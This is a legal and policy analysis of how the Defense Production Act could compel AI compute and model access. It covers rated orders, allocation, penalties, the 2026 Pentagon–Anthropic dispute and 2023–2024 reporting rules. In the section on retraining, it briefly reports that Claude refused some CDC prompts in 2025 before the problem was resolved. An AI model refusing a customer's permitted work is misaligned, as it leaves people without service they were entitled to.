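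The Defense Production Act's 1950 definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 11 attacks.

An order for computing time to repair power plant software or train a model for the Navy would easily fit this definition. An order meant to help American companies stay ahead of Chinese competitors would be harder to defend, because the government would have to rely on the words "economic security", which appear only in the definition of critical infrastructure.

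Mehra argues that the Act does not cover a shortage in a single industry unless the shortage has wider effects on defense. On that view, Donald Trump went too far when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and so did Joe Biden when he gave infant formula makers priority for ingredients. Mehra's reading is reasonable, but both orders took effect. A company that receives a doubtful order will probably have to comply first and argue later about whether the Act applies.

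### Who can place an order

The president rarely needs to sign anything, because Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama issued in March 2012, delegates most of the Title I powers to cabinet departments. The law firm Covington calls the order the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the Act in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026).

The order assigns each type of resource to a department. The Agriculture Department handles food, Health and Human Services health resources, Transportation civil transport, and the Pentagon water. An agriculture regulation republished by Lexaris, a legal database, refers companies to the Commerce Department for "all other materials, services, and facilities." Chips, servers and cloud services fall into that category.

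The Commerce Department has authorized other agencies, chiefly the Pentagon, to use its priority power when buying for approved programs. Each program first needs a written determination that it promotes the national defense, made by the secretary of defense for military programs and by the secretary of homeland security for most civilian ones. A contracting officer can then place a compulsory order with a cloud company as part of an ordinary purchase.

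Trump amended the 2012 order twice in 2026, both times over energy. In March, he let the energy secretary share Commerce's previously exclusive power over supplies needed to increase domestic energy production. The same order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), confirmed that department heads can use powers the president has already delegated without asking him first. In September, he also gave the interior secretary a share and sent energy disputes between the two secretaries to the National Energy Dominance Council, according to the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Neither amendment changes who can order chips or cloud capacity, but a data center could now receive an energy order from either department.

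The September funding law extended the Act only to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably still place rated orders under certain contracts already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

### What a rated order contains, and when a company can refuse it

A rated order is a contract or order that carries a DPA priority rating. The two ratings are DO, which takes priority over unrated orders, and DX, which takes priority over both DO and unrated orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of its most important programs. Commerce can also issue a directive that outranks DO and DX orders.

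Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires four things in a rated order:

- a rating with a program symbol, such as DO-A7 for military electronics and communications equipment
- a specific delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulation

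A rated order must include a specific delivery date, and "immediately" or "as soon as possible" does not count as one. An official's letter demanding capacity "immediately" is therefore not a valid rated order.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness can set a much shorter deadline. The minimum is 12 hours if the agency is preparing for an imminent hazard and six hours if the hazard has already occurred. A cloud company might therefore have only six hours to answer an order issued after a cyberattack.

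A company must generally accept every rated order it receives, and it cannot charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. What counts as comparable is debatable for cloud capacity, because providers usually charge much more for capacity at short notice than for capacity reserved years ahead.

The company must reject a rated order if it can't meet the requested delivery date. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with DO or DX orders it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with DX orders it has already accepted. In each case, it must offer the earliest delivery date it can meet. It can't reject a rated order because of a conflict with unrated or lower-rated orders.

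In five other situations, the company may reject the order if it chooses, as long as it does not discriminate among customers.

| Ground for rejection | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | A cloud provider could refuse an agency that will not pay on its usual schedule. |
| The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service | A lab that sells only access to its models could refuse an order for the weights. |
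| The supplier makes or acquires the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in two years | A company could refuse to rent out a cluster that it uses only to train its own models. |
| The buyer is not the US government, and supplies the same item or service itself | A cloud provider could refuse a rated order from a competing provider. |
| Accepting would violate another Commerce order under the DPA | A provider could refuse if Commerce had already reserved the same accelerators for someone else. |

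Under the own-use ground, companies with similar hardware can have very different obligations. A company that has kept its accelerators for itself can refuse to rent them out, but one that has rented some out, as SpaceX has to Anthropic and Google, must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. Suppose a company owned 200,000 accelerators last year and rented out 50,000. If it now owns 400,000, it would have to accept rated orders for up to 100,000, because it previously rented out a quarter of its capacity. A company may not realize when it signs a lease that renting out spare capacity creates this obligation.

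All of these grounds are defaults, which the regulation lets Commerce override. It is disputed whether the Act itself allows Commerce to compel a company to supply something it has never sold. This dispute matters most for orders to alter a model, and less for ordinary chip rental, because the company already sells what the government wants.

### A rated order for 30,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 accelerators. It has committed 80,000 to unrated customers, and the other 20,000 are free. The Navy places a DO order for the use of 30,000 throughout June. A missile defense program then places a DX order for 15,000 over the same month.

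The two orders need 45,000 accelerators in total. The provider has 20,000 free, so it has to take the other 25,000 from its unrated customers, who keep 55,000 of the 80,000 they were promised. The DX rating does not hurt the Navy here because the provider can fill both orders.

If the Navy had ordered 90,000 instead, the two orders would total 105,000. The missile program would still get its 15,000, the Navy would get 85,000, and the unrated customers would get nothing. The provider would have to tell the Navy immediately that 5,000 accelerators would be late, explain why, and give a new delivery date.

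| | Navy orders 30,000 | Navy orders 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DX order (missile defense) | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| DO order (Navy) | 30,000 | 85,000 |
| Left for unrated customers | 55,000 | 0 |
| Unrated customers' shortfall | 25,000 | 80,000 |

The sequence of the orders matters too. If the provider had accepted the DX order first, it would have had to reject the Navy's order for 90,000, because filling it on time would have interfered with an earlier rated order. The Navy could then have ordered 85,000 and ended up in the same position after some delay.

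The regulation does not specify which unrated customers should lose capacity. The provider could cut them all by the same proportion, protect its largest accounts, or follow its contracts. A provider that also develops its own models would have a reason to cut outside customers first, including competing labs. A government order for computing time could therefore change which lab finishes its next model first, even if officials did not intend that.

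The wording of the order also affects how many customers lose capacity. The regulation requires a provider to rearrange its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. Using 30,000 accelerators throughout June amounts to 21.6 million accelerator-hours. If the Navy instead asked for that much computing by the end of August, the provider could supply it with about 10,000 accelerators, assuming the job can run more slowly on fewer chips. Without the DX order, all of these would come from the 20,000 free accelerators, and no customer would lose capacity.

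### Where rules for goods fit badly

Commerce wrote most of these rules for factories. A factory that makes radar sets can build up stock, and a civilian customer delayed by a military order still gets the same set a month later. Computing time cannot be stored, and while a hospital that loses access to accelerators in June can get computing time in July, that does not help if it needed the results in June.

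When two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier must fill the one with the earlier delivery date first. This rule is simple to apply to shipments, but when two cloud contracts overlap for six months, the regulation does not settle whether the delivery date is the start or the end of the service. An agency can avoid the problem by giving both dates in its order and stating how much capacity it needs each month.

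Accelerators are also less interchangeable than sheets of aluminum. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place. If the Navy needs 30,000 chips in a single cluster, 20,000 free chips scattered across several sites may be useless. The provider would then have to remove customers from a large cluster and try to move them to the scattered chips, which might not suit them either. The shortfall could therefore be larger than the 10,000-chip difference between what the Navy needs and what is free.

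Commerce's rules also exclude communications services covered by a 2012 executive order on emergency communications. This exclusion probably doesn't cover renting accelerators, since the customer is buying computation. It might cover the network links between data centers, in which case the rules would apply to the chips but not to the connections they need.

If a lab already sells access to a model, a rated order under the Defense Production Act puts the government's requests ahead of everyone else's. An agency that wanted an unreleased model would be in a weaker position, because the lab could argue that it has never supplied that service to anyone, or that the model is only for its own use.

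### Suppliers, and chips made in Taiwan

A company that buys something to fill a rated order must put the same rating on that purchase. The regulation's example is a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, which must also use the DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors. The supplier must then do the same with its own suppliers, and so on through the whole supply chain. A company doesn't have to pass on the rating for purchases below $125,000, or below half the government's threshold for simplified purchasing if that is higher, as long as the goods will arrive on time without it.

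An order to a lab can turn into an order to its cloud provider. OpenAI, for example, rents almost all its computing capacity. If the Pentagon placed a DO order with OpenAI for model access and OpenAI needed more capacity to fill it, OpenAI would have to place a DO order with a provider. The provider would then serve OpenAI ahead of unrated customers, which could include other labs.

A cloud provider has fewer ways to pass the burden on. The regulation lets a company use a rating automatically only for items that become part of what it delivers, and for packaging, services and maintenance supplies. If the provider wanted to use the Navy's rating to buy another 25,000 accelerators so that no customer lost capacity, it would probably need specific permission from Commerce or the ordering agency, because accelerators that stay in its own data center look more like production equipment. It could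 try to rent capacity from a competitor with a rated order, but the competitor may refuse a buyer that supplies the same service. Without help from officials, the provider's unrated customers are likely to bear most of the shortage.

If an agency places a rated order for a supercomputer, the chips become part of the product, so the rating passes from the server maker to Nvidia. Nvidia must then fill the order from its inventory or divert chips that are ready for unrated customers. But most of Nvidia's accelerators come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and an American rating doesn't bind a factory there. The Pentagon has arrangements with several allied governments for requesting priority from companies in their countries, but these depend on cooperation. TSMC's plant in Arizona would have to accept a rated order, although chips made there may still have to go abroad for packaging.

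A rated order can give the government priority for chips that have reached the United States, but it can't make TSMC produce more. In a crisis over Taiwan, the chips already installed in American data centers might be the only large supply officials could use, so orders for cloud capacity would become more important than orders for chips.

### Penalties, and protection from customers' lawsuits

Refusing a valid order is a crime only if it is willful. Under 50 U.S.C. 4513, the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law can raise the fine for a company, but it would still be small for a business that earns billions of dollars each quarter. The prison term is a more serious threat to the executives who make the decision. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and probably would if it urgently needed the capacity.

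A company can ask Commerce to adjust an order or grant an exception on grounds of exceptional hardship, but it must normally keep complying while Commerce considers the request.

When a provider breaks its promises to other customers by obeying an order, the Act protects it from damages. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, this protection covers anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service lists this section among the few that do not expire with the rest of the Act.

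In the first version of the Navy example, the customers who lost 25,000 accelerators could not recover damages from the provider. If the provider had used the order as an excuse to take 35,000, it would have trouble defending the extra 10,000, which the order did not require. A careful provider will therefore record how it decided which customers to cut and by how much.

A federal appeals court interpreted this protection broadly in 1976. Eastern Air Lines had sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, when military work had priority. The court ruled that the manufacturer could rely on the Act even where the government had asked for priority informally. A cloud provider that gave the Pentagon priority over other customers after a phone call might have the same defense, but its case would be much easier if it had received a rated order.

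The protection doesn't help the displaced customers, who still lose the capacity and get no compensation under this part of the Act. A startup that depends on a single provider might want a contract that entitles it to a refund or lets it leave if it loses its accelerators to a rated order.

### Allocation

Rated orders burden only the companies the government buys from. That is tolerable for a few thousand accelerators, but if officials needed several hundred thousand for a year, a few orders could take all of one provider's capacity and none of its competitors'. The allocation power is designed for shortages on that scale.

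Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security set the current standards for allocation in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), because Congress had required such rules in 2009. The current text, *Allocation Actions* (eCFR), makes allocation a last resort that Commerce may use only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or if relying on them would cause "severe and prolonged disruption" to supplies for the normal economy.

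Commerce must also distribute the burden equitably among suppliers. If three providers have 150,000, 100,000 and 50,000 accelerators, and the government needs 30,000, the natural approach would be to take a tenth from each, or 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000. Commerce also may not ration services at the retail level, which seems to rule out limits on how often individual subscribers can use a chatbot.

Before it acts, Commerce must prepare a plan that describes the shortage, lists the suppliers, states the quantities and dates, and assesses the effect on civilian users. These rules don't require Commerce to publish the plan or show it to the companies affected, so a company might have to go to court to find out why it received an order.

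Allocation orders come in three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. For example, Commerce could tell a provider to keep 20,000 accelerators available for the national laboratories, though some might sit idle until orders came. An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular defense use, such as 40,000 accelerators for military model training. A directive is the most flexible form because it can require a company to stop or reduce production, stop using certain facilities, or divert them to another purpose.

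A company that receives one of these orders has far less room to refuse than with a rated order. If it cannot comply fully, it must explain why and do as much as it can. But every order must have start and end dates, so an order to reserve accelerators "until further notice" would be defective, and Commerce would have to reissue it with an end date.

The regulation allows a directive to stop production, but only in response to short supply. Officials who wanted to halt a training run only because they considered it dangerous would struggle to explain which shortage the order relieved. They could make that case if they wanted the accelerators for the Navy.

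The Act sets a stricter test for government control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The commerce secretary must find in writing that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense. The secretary must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supplies badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The finding goes to the president through two White House advisers, and the president must approve it.

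The regulation requires this finding only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition for using Title I in general. A provider would probably lose if it challenged the Navy's order for 30,000 accelerators on the ground that no one had made the finding. The same argument would be much stronger against a plan that divided all new accelerators in the country among hospitals, banks and AI labs.

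The word "material" also creates a difficulty. An accelerator is clearly a material, but cloud capacity is more naturally a service, so the government could argue that it may ration cloud capacity across the whole economy without making the finding. Customers could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that renting out a chip is such a service. The customers seem to have the better argument, because otherwise the government could avoid having to make the finding by rationing the use of the chips instead of the chips themselves.

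### How little the government has used allocation

The main precedent is the Korean War, when the government rationed steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers. Officials gave agencies quotas of metal, which the agencies divided among manufacturers. Compute resembles those metals in that many industries need it and more for one means less for another. But the comparison is imperfect, because the country was at war then and Congress had just passed the Act to support the war effort.

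During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used this power to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic needs, Rozenshtein writes. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. Trump's better-known order to General Motors to make ventilators relied instead on the powers to prioritize orders and compel companies to accept them. That order is the closer precedent for an order to a single AI company, while the export restriction is closer to a rule for the whole cloud industry.

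James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. That disuse would count against the government under the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein quotes Baker describing the allocation power's broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching." But Congress used the word "allocate" and plainly meant it, so the government would not be stretching an obscure phrase as it did with tariffs. A temporary set-aside of a tenth of each provider's accelerators would have a good chance in court, but an open-ended plan to decide which companies may train large models would not.

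### What Congress learns about Title I

The Defense Production Act Committee, made up of officials from the agencies that use the Act, provides most of the reports Congress receives on Title I. This reporting is the committee's main job in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each year it sends the House and Senate committees that oversee the Act a report on agencies' plans for using priorities and allocations, with recommendations and current copies of the rules.

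The annual report covers planning and policy. Title I does not require the government to notify Congress before it places a rated order, or to say afterwards which customers lost capacity. Under Title III, the part of the Act that finances industry, the president must normally notify the committees in writing before making loans totaling more than $50 million. A rated order could take $1 billion of computing time from other customers without the advance notice that a $60 million loan to a chip factory would normally require.

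## Demanding a changed AI model: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes Claude. The military already had Claude but wanted to use it in ways that its contract ruled out. This raised the question of whether the DPA can make a company supply something different from what it sells.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

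American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's terms allowed some work that Anthropic's ordinary terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought.

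On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned the request into a general policy. His memorandum, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, directed officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. His objection to surveillance was that much of it is legal, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled it out. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

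The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) criticizes how the government acted but treats the Pentagon's argument as serious.

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. He might instead invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The Friday deadline was more than four months earlier than the one in his memorandum.

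Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. The Pentagon had offered new contract language, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it made "virtually no progress" on the main issues, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On Friday at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

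The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a DPA order. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday. The district court's August ruling mentions the Act only as something Hegseth had proposed using. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) does not list a DPA order among the government actions the company wanted the court to strike down, though Anthropic would have had every reason to include one.

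Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, which a DPA order could have required. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. Neither man named a law that would compel it to keep working. Nobody had to test whether the government could compel it, because Amodei had already offered to keep the models available while the Pentagon changed suppliers.

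### Earlier access to the same model

The government's legal position would have been strongest if it had asked only that Anthropic serve it before its other customers. Anthropic already sells access to Claude, so this would have been a routine rated order, and Rozenshtein notes that the power to issue one was not in dispute. The company could have argued about delivery dates or capacity, but it would have had little basis for disputing the government's right to priority.

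But such an order would have done little to help Hegseth. The Pentagon already had Claude on its own systems, and faster service would not have removed the two restrictions. The government also has not needed an order to see new models early. Anthropic briefed senior officials before it made its Mythos model available outside the company in April 2026, and later gave government partners access.

### The same model without contractual limits

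This was probably the demand behind the threat. The district court describes Hegseth's warning as a threat to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. On the day of the meeting, Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also described a threat to use the software without the company's agreement. Grantham-Philips reported that officials might go further and make Anthropic adapt the model itself.

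The government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms. Facts that emerged in court support that argument. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. Removing the restrictions would have required a new contract but no engineering. The DPA's allocation clause also lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense, and a government lawyer could call unrestricted use one of those conditions.

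Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells. A car rental company that forbids racing could make a similar argument. If a customer demanded a rental without that rule, the car would be the same, but the company could fairly say that it had never offered such a rental.

The Commerce Department's rules on rated orders give Anthropic a reason to refuse whether its restrictions are part of the product or only terms of sale. It can say in the first case that it does not supply Claude without them, and in the second that the Pentagon won't accept its regular terms. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic has no regular terms, since it had already relaxed them for military customers, but every version of the military terms had included the two disputed restrictions.

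The Commerce Department can override both grounds for refusal, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted in saying that the government might try to overrule Anthropic. Hegseth would therefore have needed Commerce's help. After an override, the dispute would be about what the Act allows rather than what the regulation allows, because Commerce can't order anything Congress has not authorized.

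The allocation clause might avoid these grounds for refusal, but Commerce's rules reserve it for shortages that rated orders cannot solve. The government would have struggled to show a shortage after Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Its best reply is that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time, so a replacement would take months to install. That would justify an order to keep supplying Claude for a while, but it is a weaker reason for removing the restrictions, since the military had worked under them for two years.

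Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expected the government to lose and told Grantham-Philips that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is more sympathetic to the government, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. But Thayer was defending the supply-chain designation, and accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The DPA's power to make companies accept contracts would take that choice away. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) takes a broader view of the Act, urging Trump to use it to resolve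 the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. If the Act allows that, it could presumably also be used to remove two restrictions from a military contract, but the copyright proposal would itself be a novel use of the law.

Of the three possible demands, this one's outcome is the hardest to predict. The government would have a respectable argument, particularly for a short order while it looked for another supplier.

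### A retrained model

Removing the contractual limits might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because a model's training can also lead it to refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem without a legal fight. Claude Gov refuses less often, but Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, infers that it might still refuse to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

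If it did, the Pentagon would need a different model. The district court found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before replacing the old one. Anthropic could cite that finding to show that a retrained Claude is a new product.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that removing trained safeguards produces a "fundamentally different system" whose behavior in high-stakes situations is unpredictable. They probably overstate this, because Anthropic reduced Claude Gov's refusals for classified work and still considered the result safe enough to sell to the military. But training a model to handle secret documents is a much smaller change than preparing it to select targets, and Anthropic says it has never tested Claude for selecting targets.

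The Act's text also gives the government an argument. As Rozenshtein points out, the definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining Claude could be described that way. Anthropic has already built custom models for the government, called Claude Gov, so it would find it harder to argue that custom training is a service it doesn't perform. It would have to define the service more narrowly, as training a model for uses it considers unsafe.

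The definition still does not settle whether a company must provide a service it has never offered. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think the Act lets the government force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, disagrees. He writes that if Congress meant to require that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

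Baker's point would also support an argument under the major questions doctrine. The government would respond that the DPA is explicitly about directing private industry, and that a dispute over one contract worth up to $200 million is not a claim to vast power. Anthropic would reply that the principle matters more than the contract's value, because if officials can order one lab to remove safeguards from its model, they could order any manufacturer to remove a safety feature it considers essential.

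The lack of precedent would also weaken the government's case. Dodge said that no one had used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. An order to retrain Claude would be among the hardest to defend, and the government would probably lose.

### The comparison with Apple

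In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in one case by writing software that would weaken the phone's security. Apple had the technical ability but objected to creating something that undermined its own product. Anthropic could object to retraining Claude on the same grounds.

The FBI relied on a different, older law, the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work but does not itself give the government power to demand a product. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request and wrote that the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer." The DPA does let the government compel companies to act, so Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

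The dispute also ended without a ruling from an appeals court. A magistrate judge in California had ordered Apple to help, and the FBI withdrew that case after it got into the phone another way. Anthropic could cite the New York decision to show that a judge may hesitate to make a company work against its own product, but no court would have to follow that decision. The comparison is of little use against a demand to remove contractual limits, because Anthropic's engineers would not have to build anything.

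### Whether training a model is speech

Anthropic might also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of social media platforms' choices about how to arrange other people's posts are protected expression. But several justices doubted how far that principle extends to algorithms, as Rozenshtein notes, so the case gives Anthropic only limited support.

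Özden thinks *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is more useful. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because she would have to express a message she disagreed with. Anthropic writes a long statement of values, which it calls a constitution, and trains Claude on it. Its staff also make judgments during training, such as whether the model refuses too many requests. Özden argues that an order to rewrite the constitution and train a new model would compel expression, as an order to design a website would.

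But in *303 Creative* both sides had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Supreme Court never had to decide what makes a product expressive. Anthropic would have to prove that its model is. Özden treats the model's weights as the finished work. Mark and Scher, in their analysis of secrecy rules for AI research, doubt that the First Amendment protects weights at all. The argument is also harder to make for a military model, because few people outside the government would see its answers or take them for Anthropic's opinions.

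In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others put forward a different theory, that the model's answers are the company's speech. Özden identifies a gap in this theory. The Pentagon could use the DPA to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, then run the model itself. Anthropic would no longer be producing the answers, so they would be harder to call its speech. Protecting the training would close that gap.

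It would also make AI harder to regulate. A law against training civilian robots to kill people, for instance, would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Özden answers that lawmakers could regulate what the robot does and let the company decide how to comply, perhaps with a physical lock. That works for a robot but less well for a model that gives dangerous advice, because its words cause the harm.

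No court has had to choose between these theories. The district court ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements about AI safety, a more familiar kind of First Amendment violation, and did not decide whether training a model is speech. The speech argument would have helped Anthropic less against the demand it probably faced, since deleting two clauses from a contract doesn't require training a model with different values.

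### Calling a company both essential and a risk

Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a danger to military systems or to treat its product as vital to national defense. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory".

The military can depend on a product and still worry that the supplier will withdraw it, so designating a supplier a risk and forcing it to keep supplying are less contradictory than they seem. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who think the designation was unlawful, accept that a supplier able to restrict uses during an operation could be a weak point. But that is a concern about reliability, while the statute behind Hegseth's designation deals with an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. Someone who feared sabotage would not normally force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the system.

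The contradiction is worst for compelled retraining. In court, the government said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. An order to retrain Claude would have required officials to rely on a company they distrusted, and had just coerced, to build a new model that it could alter in this way.

The dispute over contract terms seems to explain both threats better than a fear of sabotage does. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard a challenge to a parallel designation, said the government made that designation because Anthropic refused to authorize the two uses. The courts have since disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. The district court counted Hegseth's threat of a DPA order as evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic dangerous. Threatening a DPA order may therefore weaken the government's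 case for other measures later.

If the Pentagon issued a DPA order for Claude now, Anthropic's lawyers would surely quote Trump's statement, "We don't need it, we don't want it." The government could reply that its needs have changed. By April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos.

### Using the threat without an order

Hegseth might not have needed a strong legal case. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and quotes Baker's observation that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage". A company that refuses a DPA order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein and Bullock think it would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days to get. Many companies would rather negotiate than go to court.

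Anthropic didn't give in, so the threat failed in this direct test of the theory. Its effect on other companies is less clear. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, so the ultimatum to Anthropic can't fully explain its decision. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within a day of the designation and said the deal kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein suspect that the deal's published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use".

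The threat also risked losing votes for the DPA, which needs support from both parties to keep being renewed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress still extended the Act in September.

The administration has since relied on its power as a customer. In June Trump told agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains. Officials can apply this pressure without making any finding under the DPA. A company can still turn down a contract, but it may lose its other government work.

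## Demanding information from AI companies, and letting them coordinate

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) contains two powers that are milder than a compulsory order. Section 705 lets officials demand information from companies. Section 708 lets competitors cooperate on a defense problem without breaking antitrust law. Joe Biden's administration used section 705 on AI developers, and Donald Trump invoked section 708 for weapons makers in June 2026.

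### What officials can ask, and how they must treat the answers

Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) applies to any person. It lets the president require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the DPA, though the president has discretion to decide what qualifies. In 2003 Congress also authorized him to collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense. An official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A lab that had given its test results to one agency could therefore object to a survey from another.

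A company can ask for confidential treatment of what it submits. Officials may then not disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule, or a company that willfully refuses to answer, faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses a rated order. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a court to order compliance. Defying that order is contempt of court, which a large lab would probably fear more than the fine.

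The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of these inquiries as surveys of particular industries, under procedures in its *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). According to the Department of Commerce, most surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research. In one survey, the bureau assures companies that their answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding. Section 705 does not provide that assurance, so a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon would want it in writing.

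The power to demand information continues, by its own wording, for two years after the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapses. If Congress lets the DPA expire on December 11, officials could still argue that companies must answer a survey, though a company might reply that little of the Act is left to administer.

### The reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 used the DPA to make developers of the largest models report on the models' training, the ownership and security of their weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform 10²⁰ operations per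 second.

The administration began enforcing the requirement in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing results across companies.

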